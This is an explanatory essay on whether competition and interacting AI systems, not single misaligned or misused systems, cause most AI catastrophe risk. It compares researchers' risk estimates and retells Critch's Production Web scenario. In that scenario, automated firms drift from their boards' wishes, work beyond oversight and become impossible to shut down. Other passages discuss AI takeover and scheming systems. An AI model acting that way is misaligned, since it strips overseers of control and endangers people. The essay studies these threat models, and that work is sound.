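# The case that competition and interacting systems cause most AI catastrophe risk

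## What structural risk means and how a share of risk is counted

Some researchers think most of the expected harm from advanced AI will come from competition between firms and states, from people handing decisions over to machines, and from interactions among many AI systems. They think a smaller share will come from a single AI system turning against its makers or a single person using one as a weapon.

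The harm at issue is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Researchers classify the routes to such an outcome by cause. *Misuse* means people deliberately using AI to do serious harm, such as a terrorist group using a model to help build a weapon. *Misalignment* means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not want. Many researchers include misalignment in a wider class of *accidents*, which covers any harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended. If a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone, that is an accident in this sense, even if the car has no aims. *Structural risk*, the newest and least settled of these terms, is risk that arises from the incentives and relations between actors, where no single actor's malice or error explains the harm. The usual comparison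 is climate change. Drivers don't intend to heat the planet, their engines work as designed, and one driver who gives up the car changes almost nothing.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a close variant of this scheme. It sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, since that largely decides which remedies could work. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. A *mistake* is harm that an AI system causes without knowing it. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural harms come from several people, organisations or AI systems together, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them. Shah and colleagues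 call structural risks "a much bigger category" but leave them out of the paper, because each tends to need its own remedy, often new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply alone.

### The last step in the causal chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk from AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper. They argue that the terms "misuse" and "accident" direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Remedies then focus on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on access to dangerous tools, and punishment for culprits. But a technology can cause harm much earlier, by changing people's incentives.

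They illustrate this with the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables meant that European states had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped push governments that mostly thought they were defending themselves into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If this reading is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

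Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose a counterfactual test of how much the risk would have fallen if the agent nearest to the harm had behaved better. If the harm came from misuse, a change in that person's motives or access would have cut the risk a good deal. If it came from an accident, a more patient or competent engineer might have done the same. If the cause was structural, the risk would have stayed about the same, because someone else would soon have been in the same position under the same pressure. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set it off. The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch calls something very similar a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which continues whichever agents carry out its steps.

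AI and social structure affect each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI changing the structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after a surprise attack. AI that processes sensor data well enough might let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines. Even a government that only wants to defend itself has a reason to escalate first in a crisis if it fears losing its arsenal. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

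Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a car crash to show how structure can change AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but they would still have worked under the same pressure. Regulators and courts can change such pressures within a country, but no authority can do so between states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore expect the problem to be harder in military AI, where each side may accept a risk of accidents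 because it fears its rival has already done so.

The Uber case also shows that the claim that most AI risk is structural can reasonably be about either particular harms or how often such harms happen. One engineer who left the brake on would have saved that pedestrian, so the crash isn't a structural harm by the DeepMind test. Zwetsloot and Dafoe can answer that they are asking about *risk*, meaning how often such crashes will happen across all the firms in Uber's position, and one conscientious engineer makes little difference to that rate.

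Later work mostly follows Zwetsloot and Dafoe in treating structure as a cause of the other categories of risk. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, treats misuse and system failure as the more immediate causes of harm and traces them to prior social conditions and features of the technology, and to feedback loops that make matters worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that many social factors plausibly lower the chance of both an AI takeover and catastrophic misuse, as one would expect if the two share causes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes "competitive dynamics" as making developers and states more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts disagree about how fixed those pressures are. One expects AI firms to knowingly release harmful products, even more than car and chemical companies have. Another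 thinks a little coordination would help a lot, and suggests that developers could form a mutual insurance company and use it to police each other.

### Doubts about the category

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, wants people to stop dividing AI risk into accident and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), he expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and ignore the costs to others, because he takes this to be the default for any such technology without regulation. In his view, calling the result an accident excuses people who should have known better, and calling it misuse suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are just "somewhat selfish", he writes, and will trade some existential risk for a large personal benefit. He concludes that the large majority of existential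 risk from AI is structural.

The replies on the forum LessWrong were mainly about Krueger's reading of the word "accident". Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" was the word that implied nobody was to blame. Krueger agreed this was a good point, but worried that talk of blame leads people to think developers only need to be more careful. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the distinction between accident and misuse for a different reason. He argued that newcomers tend to assume the danger is somebody who *wants* AI to kill everyone, so people need a term for AI killing everyone against the wishes of those who switched it on. He later accepted that the two terms leave a gap. If two countries at war both use powerful AI systems and humanity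 dies in the crossfire, every system may have done what its side asked, and neither side would necessarily count as misusing AI.

Much of this exchange is about the connotations of one English word and implies nothing about the size of any risk. Byrnes's crossfire case is more substantial because it fits neither of the old categories, whatever they are called.

Krueger referred his readers to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a primer by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone that undercuts his main claim. The primer describes structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. If that's right, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how important structural causes are to a given risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. They still think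 two groups of cases are worth naming: AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, and risks like nuclear war that aren't really "AI risks" but that AI makes worse.

Clarke later grew more sceptical, writing in the discussion under the primer that the terminology "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". He said that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of them. One could still label each case by its main cause, but it's unclear what "mostly incentives" would mean. A participant in the same discussion proposed borrowing the law's scale of fault, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence down to pure accident. Krueger's developers would count as reckless, since they know of a chance of harm and accept it. But the scale applies to one actor's conduct at a time,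 so it doesn't cover a disaster in which everyone acted reasonably given what the others were doing, which is the case people wanted the word "structural" to describe.

Even authors who keep the category set its boundaries in different places. Later in their paper, Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes act over a long enough time that people could in principle counteract them. Gradual loss of human control to AI systems in politics and the economy fits that definition. A war that automated forces start and finish in an afternoon doesn't, although it fits their other definition.

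### Two readings of the claim

People often switch between two meanings of "most AI catastrophe risk is structural." The first is that structural causes *contribute* to most catastrophes. The second is that structure is a *distinct source* of catastrophe, one that would remain even if every AI system did what its owner wanted and nobody misused any, and that this source accounts for more risk than all others combined.

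Even someone who worries mainly about misalignment can easily accept the contributory reading. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) makes one of the most careful cases for worrying about misaligned systems that seek power, and it lists externalities and competition among the key risk factors. A company can rationally deploy a system that might be misaligned, because most of the expected harm falls on the rest of the world. In a race, safety work slows a developer down, so a developer that cuts corners gives its rivals a reason to cut them too, and the pressure builds until everyone has either accepted more risk or dropped out. Krueger similarly observes that the stories of doom told by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the dangers of misaligned AI, are full of races and of teams that talk themselves into skimping on safety.

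None of this supports the distinct-source reading, because in Carlsmith's argument and Yudkowsky's stories a misaligned system still does the damage. Some critics hold that the same is true of nearly every structural story. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as separate mechanisms that can start a catastrophe. It argues that although these mechanisms interact, this doesn't justify combining them into one equation, and that evidence for one step of a pathway isn't evidence for the whole pathway. Proof that AI companies are racing therefore establishes a contributing cause, but doesn't show that a race between well-behaved systems would end in catastrophe.

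### Counting shares when causes combine

Even after separating the readings, we need a rule for counting what "most" means. Suppose there are 100 possible AI catastrophes, all equally bad and equally likely, and we know what each would need in order to happen. In this invented example, thirty need both a misaligned system and a race between developers, which counts as structure. Twenty need only misalignment, and twenty need only structure. Another twenty need both misuse and racing, as when a rushed release puts a dangerous model into a terrorist's hands. The last ten need only misuse.

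Epidemiologists face the same problem when several habits cause one disease, and they have a standard measure for it. Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, define the share of a disease attributable to some exposure as

(cases now − cases if nobody had the exposure) ÷ cases now.

Without structure, 30 of the 100 catastrophes would still happen, 20 from misalignment alone and 10 from misuse alone. The attributable share of structure is therefore (100 − 30) ÷ 100, or 70%. The table gives this count and two others for each cause.

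| Cause | Necessary in | Only cause in | Credit if joint causes split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 70 | 20 | 45 |
| Misalignment | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Misuse | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 100 |

The total is 150 because fifty of the catastrophes needed two causes. Removing either cause would have prevented them, so each of the fifty counts once under each heading. The same thing happens in real health statistics. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* calculates the effect of removing each risk factor while the others stay the same, and for some conditions, such as heart disease, the shares can total more than 100%. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, cite published shares for five causes of oesophageal cancer that total 115.8%.

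Lee and Wu also show how much the sole-cause count can differ from the attributable share. They attribute 19.7% of oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan to smoking only, 18.5% to chewing betel quid only, 27.1% to the two together, and 34.7% to neither. Ending betel quid chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths, far more than the 18.5% due to chewing alone, because it would also prevent the deaths caused by the two together.

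Lee and Wu leave open how to divide the credit for a joint case between two causes. An equal split is the simplest answer, and it has some theoretical support. *Mathematical indices for the influence of risk factors on the lethality of a disease* proves that equal division gives the same result as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group produces jointly. A cause's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when the causes are introduced one at a time, in every possible order. Structure adds 20 catastrophes if it comes first, 50 if it comes after misalignment only, 40 after misuse only, and 70 if it comes last. Of the six orders, it comes first in two, after misalignment only in one, after misuse only in one, and last in two, so the average is (20 + 20 + 50 + 40 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 45.

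Whether most of the risk in this example is structural depends on the counting method. Structure was necessary for well over half of the catastrophes, but it was the sole cause of only a fifth, the same share as misalignment. If credit is split equally among causes, structure is the largest single cause but still accounts for less than half of the risk. Two people could therefore agree about all 100 cases and still disagree about whether most of the risk is structural.

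The example makes at least one simplifying assumption, which is that nothing replaces a cause once it is removed. If a less competitive AI industry would have built the same misaligned system five years later, ending the race only postpones some of those 30 joint catastrophes, and 70 is too high a figure for structure.

How the cases are sorted matters just as much. Someone with Krueger's outlook might say that no catastrophe needed only misalignment, because developers in no hurry would have found the fault in time. If those 20 cases move into the group that also needed racing, structure becomes necessary in 90 catastrophes, remains the only cause in 20, and gets 55 under the equal split, a majority. The shift depends entirely on whether careful, unhurried developers would have built the misaligned system anyway, and no definition of structural risk can settle that.

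## How individual researchers split their estimates

Most people who put a number on AI risk give one figure for all causes together. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 round-up, lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people use such figures to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Axios describes two broad paths to disaster, in which people either turn AI into a weapon or lose control of it. The risk from competition between firms doesn't fit easily into either.

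A few researchers have broken down their total risk estimates by cause. The parts add up to the total only if they don't overlap, and they often do. For example, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse, misalignment with loss of control, and the concentration of power among a few humans as kinds of bad outcome that can occur together.

### Critch: most of the danger comes after early AGI

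In October 2024, Andrew Critch estimated an 85% chance that AI leads to human extinction by about 2050. He gave 35% to humanity losing control of one of the first few systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can). He gave an additional 50% to what he calls *industrial dehumanization*, in which people get through that first stage but then automate industry until the economy no longer needs or sustains them. If industrial dehumanization counts as structural, structural risk makes up about 59% of his total (50 ÷ 85).

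Critch's two estimates don't overlap. He told a reader that the 35% includes any extinction that follows an early loss of control, even if it happens through the automation of industry. The 50% covers only worlds in which humanity avoided that loss of control. Critch is therefore one of the few people to have estimated the risk from structural causes as a distinct source of catastrophe, rather than just a contributor.

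Critch's estimates also imply that solving the control problem would reduce total risk only slightly. Humanity gets past the early stage in 65 of 100 cases and then dies out in 50 of those 65, or 77%. Suppose researchers prevented every early loss of control, and the rescued worlds then faced the same 77% risk. Total risk would fall only from 85% to 77%, whereas preventing industrial dehumanization would bring it down to 35%. The attributable share of early loss of control is then about 10%, against 59% for industrial dehumanization. Unlike the published shares for oesophageal cancer, these add up to well under 100%, because in many of these worlds either danger alone would have been enough. Critch didn't make this calculation, and it depends on the assumption that the rescued worlds would face the same risk as the others.

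Not everyone would call all 50 points structural. Critch expects 1% to 10% of people to willingly tolerate humanity's replacement and to gain power by doing so. After talking with hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals. Such people are very different from the drivers in the climate comparison. But removing any one of them would change little, so the process passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test.

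### Christiano: about half, in a mixed category

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a more finely divided estimate in April 2023. He gave a 46% chance that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up" its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He assigned 22 of those percentage points to AI takeover, in which AI systems that don't share human values come to govern the world, and 9 to most humans dying for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism. The remaining 15 cover other permanent mistakes made while technology is changing very fast, such as people driving themselves crazy or creating a permanent dystopia.

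Causes other than takeover account for 24 of the 46 points, or about 52%. If the bad outcome is instead most humans dying within those ten years, his total is 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, so takeover accounts for a small majority.

The 24 points are an upper bound on structure as a distinct source, because they include terrorism, which is misuse, and permanent dystopia, which a dictator could create on purpose. Christiano doesn't divide the points further, but moving just two of them to misuse would leave structure with 22 of 46, or 48%. The 46% also covers deaths he wouldn't call "from AI". He thinks AI and other technologies may speed up change so much that something else soon kills people. These deaths resemble the cases Clarke and Whittlestone set apart, such as a nuclear war that AI makes more likely.

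24 points may be too low an estimate of how much structure contributes, because some of the takeover risk has structural causes too. In the discussion under his post, Christiano guessed that AI systems built by humans would have a 50% chance of taking over if nobody tried to prevent it, and a 15% chance with the efforts he realistically expects. (The other 7 points of takeover risk involve smarter systems that AI itself builds later.) He evidently thinks these efforts matter a lot, and a developer in a race can put less into them. His numbers don't show how much of the remaining 15% a less hurried industry would remove. He also doubted that "no effort" is a fully coherent alternative, since firms have commercial reasons to make their products safe.

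One participant in the same discussion gave nearly the same estimate for takeover, 24%, but assigned no probability specifically to structural causes. They assigned about 7% to catastrophic misuse, for a total of 31%. They thought the world was robust enough that derailing it would take "active effort". They also assigned 33% to outcomes that fit none of their categories, which could include a structural catastrophe.

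### Where power concentration belongs

Tom Davidson gives a much lower figure in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He was responding to a paper on *gradual disempowerment*, the slow and eventually irreversible loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the institutions that depend on them. Davidson considers worlds where developers have solved alignment and all humans lose their power anyway. He finds such scenarios coherent but guesses they are "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe", where power concentration means that a few humans end up with nearly all power. He called his notes "very rough" and based them on a couple of days' reading and thinking.

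His wording is ambiguous. If disempowerment of everyone is a tenth as likely as *each* of the other two outcomes, it accounts for about 5% (1/21) of the three outcomes' combined probability. If it's a tenth as likely as both combined, it accounts for about 9% (1/11). Both figures are far below Critch's 59%.

Part of this gap comes from classification. Davidson accepts that market competition could gradually disempower most people, while the few who own capital and control AI keep their influence, without anyone setting out to seize power. He counts this as power concentration, but it's structural by the usual definition. If we move all power concentration into the structural category, the structural share rises to 11 ÷ 21, or about 52%, on the first reading of his ratio. That figure is too high, because power concentration also includes deliberate coups that use AI, which worry him more.

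A participant in another discussion of gradual disempowerment gave about 40% to gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy combined, and about 10% to AI systems that scheme their way to a direct takeover despite countermeasures. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the disempowerment paper, replied to Davidson without giving his own estimate. His main objection was that the answer depends on what counts as "solving alignment".

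In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential. That adds 24 percentage points (0.8 × 30%), for a total of 44%. The second part is about 55% of the total, but it covers several kinds of risk, including partly misaligned AI, AI aligned to a regime with abhorrent values, and war and bioweapons on the way to superintelligence.

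Alexander says more about structure as a contributing cause. He would raise his risk estimate from 20% to 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage. He also puts the risk 20 percentage points higher with a mediocre alignment team that the company rushes than with a very good team that has years to work. Not all of that difference is structural, because a company can also neglect safety through incompetence. But it suggests that even someone who worries about hostile AI systems can attribute much of the danger to the conditions under which companies build them.

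### Researchers who have given no split

In an interview recorded in August 2025, Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who also co-wrote the disempowerment paper, how much of his probability of doom came from acute disempowerment and how much from the gradual kind. Duvenaud gave only a total, 70% to 80% by 2100, and defined doom as a world where almost everything he values has been destroyed.

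Splitting his estimate might not have meant much. He told Wiblin that the most likely future starts with some gradual disempowerment and ends in an alignment failure or a much faster takeover. Whether that counts as a structural catastrophe depends on how mixed cases are classified. His total also depends on a value judgement. If he thought a future run by the winners of unrestrained competition was good, his estimate would drop to 5% or 10%, roughly the chance he gives to a single stable power locking in bad values.

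Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that he saw a roughly 25% to 30% chance of a good future with international coordination and a democratic say over the values of AI systems. The remaining 70% to 75% includes both doom and futures that are merely worse than that good one. He expects AI takeover and extinction by default, with a race between the United States and China pushing developers towards it. On his view, competition is an important contributing cause, but misaligned AI is the direct cause of the deaths.

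Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research has estimated the consequences of AI takeover. If it happens, he expects about half of the people then alive to die and gives extinction about a 25% chance. He doesn't appear to have published a breakdown by cause. Krueger doesn't appear to have published one either, although he thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. Krueger (2026) argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that other efforts at resilience are pointless if humanity goes extinct. This argument concerns how much the risk matters and would hold whatever the cause.

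### Comparing the figures

The last column of the table shows how much of each estimate could be structural risk, counted as a distinct source of risk. "At most" marks the rows where that share also includes misuse, misalignment or deliberate seizures of power.

| Who and when | Bad outcome and time horizon | Division | Possible structural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, October 2024 | Human extinction by about 2050 | 35% early loss of control; 50% industrial dehumanization | 59% |
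| Christiano, April 2023 | Future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | 22% takeover; 9% other mass death; 15% other mistakes | At most 52% |
| Christiano, April 2023 | Most humans dead within the same ten years | 11% takeover; 9% other causes | At most 45% |
| Participant in Christiano's discussion | "Doom", no date | 24% takeover; 7% misuse | None named |
| Davidson, 2025 | Disempowerment of all humans, extreme power concentration or misalignment catastrophe, no date | Disempowerment with alignment solved ten times less likely than the others | 5–9%; at most 52% with power concentration |
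| Participant in disempowerment discussion | Disempowerment, lost democracy or AI takeover, no date | 40% disempowerment and power concentration; 10% direct takeover | At most 80% |
| Alexander, 2026 | Humanity eliminated or its potential permanently curtailed, no date | 20% hostile AI; 24% other causes | At most 55% |
| Duvenaud to Wiblin, August 2025 | Almost everything he values destroyed by 2100 | 70–80%, undivided | No split |

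These percentages are personal judgments, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Christiano told readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure, and said his answer to the same question might be 33% one day and 66% another. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, called all such numbers a "wild guess", according to Axios. The difference between Critch's 59% and Christiano's 52% therefore means nothing, but Davidson's much lower 5–9% reflects a real disagreement with Critch about whether people whose AI systems do what they want could still all lose out to competition.

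Different time horizons explain some of the remaining spread. Critch thinks that if all humans are dead by 2035, loss of control is the most likely reason, because industrial dehumanization would take until the 2040s to kill the last survivors. In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, estimated about a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years and called it his main reason for expecting mass deaths in that decade. Shlegeris and Critch could therefore agree about the next ten years while disagreeing about the next twenty-five.

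Specialists were already this divided before most of these estimates existed. In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance answered a survey that asked them to assume AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. One scenario was a war made worse by AI, one was misuse, and three involved AI systems with the wrong goals. In one of those three, AI systems pursued easily measured targets until humans permanently lost some of their influence, which other people might call a structural risk. Individual answers varied widely, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (certainty).

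## Economic competition that leaves humans out

The idea behind Critch's 50% estimate for industrial dehumanization dates to his 2021 piece *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A multipolar world is one in which several powerful AI systems, firms or states coexist and none dominates. The piece describes several ways humanity could die out because of AI without any single person, company or machine being the cause. Its main story is called the Production Web.

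### The Production Web

In the story, an advance lets software combine planning with an understanding of ordinary language. Rival technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can run their staff directly. Firms that still leave most decisions to people fall behind, so the tools spread through nearly every industry and even replace some chief executives.

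Automated firms also negotiate faster, and they increasingly do business with each other. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities trade with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually these companies can operate without buying anything from outside the group. Within a few years, software and robots replace the group's remaining human workers, who leave with generous payoffs. Critch later revised the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (2023), where the average quality of life rises in almost every country at this stage.

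Regulators can't keep up. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a useful paper trail. Lawsuits fail because antitrust law judges companies mainly by their effect on consumers, who are getting cheap goods. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone is sure that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't.

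It may seem odd that a board would let this happen to its own company. Critch explained in the discussion under his post that an automated chief executive would at first meet the board regularly to check that it was doing what the members wanted. The board would then notice that these meetings made the company slow, and tell the system to act without them. The system might warn that its decisions would drift from the board's wishes, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. (Critics reply that a system which drifts like this is simply misaligned.)

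### One process, several casts

Critch retells the story with different actors. In one version, engineers automate their own work first and managers follow. In another, banks automate to keep pace and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the new companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either loosen their rules too or lose importance. In the fastest version, the actors are decentralised autonomous organisations, which are businesses run by software without managers. They begin by brokering deals over email. Within about a year they are winning people over with free houses and food, and soon afterwards they are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

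Critch calls what these versions have in common a robust agent-agnostic process. It's robust because it continues when someone disrupts one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter which participant carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and a person who wanders off will catch up. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one member out of it. Critch suspects that fixing or shutting down one company's AI system could likewise be harder than changing the conditions all companies face, and wouldn't be enough anyway.

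A process like this usually has a feedback loop that keeps it going. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. When a firm or country slows down, faster ones take its business, and overall automation keeps rising. Humans are slower than the machines in the story, so competition pushes them out whichever jobs are automated first. Critch applies the same idea to automated military deterrence. He doesn't think all such processes are bad, and he endorses a proposal to use market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

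Each version of the story assumes that competitive pressure is strong enough to overcome laws, owners' wishes and public alarm, so reaching the same ending several times doesn't show that the ending is hard to avoid. The retellings do show which details the main claim can do without. Objecting that banks would adapt, or that managers would keep their jobs longer than engineers, doesn't address that claim.

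### Moloch and the ascended economy

Critch credits two essays by Scott Alexander as forerunners. "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) is named after a demon in an Allen Ginsberg poem. Alexander uses the demon to represent systems that nobody can leave, even though everyone hates them. In his account, when competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they value, those who do so prosper, and the others copy them or disappear. Eventually all the remaining competitors have lost what they valued, and none of them has an edge.

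Alexander also names four restraints that have so far kept competition from ruining everything: physical limits, spare resources, the need to please customers and workers, and coordination, for example through governments. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't cut quality too far or Americans won't buy the coffee, and it can't cut wages too far or Ethiopians won't pick it. But if somebody invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the owner no longer has any commercial reason to care what the pickers want. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three restraints, and he doubts that coordination will improve enough to make up for it.

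*Ascended Economy?* (2016) applies this to whole companies. Alexander imagines a maker of electric car batteries. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers include a mother driving her child to football practice. Software and robots then replace the inventor, the workers and the executive one by one, because each replacement is profitable. An automated investment fund comes to own the company, which now sells batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. If the same happened everywhere, the economy would grow quickly without serving anyone.

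Alexander was much less sure than Critch that this could happen. He could picture a small closed loop, with one company turning steel into mining robots and another using the robots to mine steel, but he didn't know whether a whole economy could form one. The first companies have to sell to humans and later ones sell to those companies, so every chain of customers should lead back to a person, as should every chain of owners. He saw two possible exceptions. One could happen by accident, if each company in a long chain served its customer slightly wrongly until the hundredth served nobody. The other is a rich person who pays to set up a closed loop on purpose, but he couldn't see why anyone would want to.

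### Successionism

Critch gives a possible reason in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the essay that contains his 85% estimate. He thinks some people will accept machines as a successor species even if they foresee human extinction within their own lifetimes. He calls this attitude successionism and lists six motives that can lead to it. Some people care only about their own goals or their own group, and some can't see past a short-term aim. Others think humanity deserves to disappear, or would sacrifice it for a future of technologically transformed beings. Others might put an artificial partner ahead of human survival, or see AI systems as humanity's children and heirs. People with different motives can work together without saying what their motives are.

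Successionists cause harm by shifting resources from the human economy to the machine economy. The *machine economy* consists of the industries needed to build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The *human economy* includes healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, which machines can do without. The machine economy's growth makes its backers more powerful, but eventually they die too. Perfectly obedient AI wouldn't prevent this, because some of the people it obeys wouldn't mind the result. In the 2021 story, people fail to stop the companies because they like the products and later can't live without them. By 2024, Critch had added a group of people who could help stop the process but don't want to.

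The category is loosely defined. Someone who would knowingly trade humanity for a transhumanist future clearly belongs in it. But Critch compares shortsighted people to oil executives who do nothing about global warming, and those executives haven't accepted anyone's extinction and may just avoid thinking about it. His figure of 1% to 10% of humanity looks low if the category includes such people. If it excludes them, his main evidence comes from AI developers, who may not think like the people who run mines and shipping companies.

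It's also unclear how much the argument depends on successionists. If competition is fierce enough, people who love humanity will also automate their companies to avoid bankruptcy. If it's mild, successionists are a small minority whose businesses would have to grow much faster than everyone else's before their views mattered. Either way, a lot depends on how much faster a business can grow when it ignores human needs.

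### What human needs cost in growth

In a simple example, two groups of firms start out equal in size. One spends part of its income on what people need and grows 30% a year, while the other spends nothing on people and grows 50%. Each year, the faster group's size relative to the slower group's grows by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.154. The faster group holds nine tenths of the total once it is nine times as large as the other, which takes ln 9 ÷ ln 1.154, or about 15 years. If the groups instead grow 10% and 12% a year, the yearly factor is about 1.018, and reaching nine tenths takes about 122 years.

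A tenth of the total can still be a great deal, because by the time the slower group's share has fallen that far, the group is more than 50 times its original size in the first case and more than 100,000 times in the second. For people to starve, the faster group would also have to outbid them for scarce resources such as land and water, or seize those resources. The last step of the Production Web scenario depends on something like this happening, and a difference in growth rates isn't enough to cause it.

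Christiano thinks the difference would be very small. In a comment on Critch's post, he argued that competition makes firms produce and invest heavily but doesn't determine what their owners do with the proceeds. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a little of that wealth. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99% would see their share of the economy fall by about half by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the share falls by just under a third, which strengthens his argument.) He added that taxes typically move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

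Christiano also cited an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman about space colonisation. Shulman imagined one civilisation that only wants to expand and another that wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The second can expand almost as fast as the first and start creating happy lives once there's nowhere left to go. Until then its probes only need to carry some extra instructions, which might slow them by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year.

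This argument works because the second civilisation can wait. It doesn't apply directly to an economy on Earth, where people who are already alive need food and water throughout the race. Christiano's claim that their needs are cheap to meet therefore requires separate support.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. He worried about the early years, when many companies and countries are automating at once. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a business subculture that cares only about efficiency develops and makes the culture more productive. The change is too subtle to prompt a treaty or regulation. By the time the rival culture feels threatened, the first can no longer control its own businesses, so the rival lets a similar subculture grow. Critch thinks these small advantages add up.

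Both could be right about the burdens they have in mind. In the example of 50% against 30% growth, the slower group's spending on people in the first year equals 20% of its starting size. If that amount never rises, it soon becomes trivial for the growing firms, and their share of the total levels off at 37.5%, far above a tenth. Their share keeps falling only if the burden grows along with the firms. Food and housing for a stable population look more like a fixed expense. Waiting for human approval, however, can slow every decision no matter how rich the company gets, and Critch's boards cancel their meetings to avoid that delay. Neither man put the disagreement this way, but it suggests that Critch's case depends more on the slowness of human oversight than on the cost of keeping people alive.

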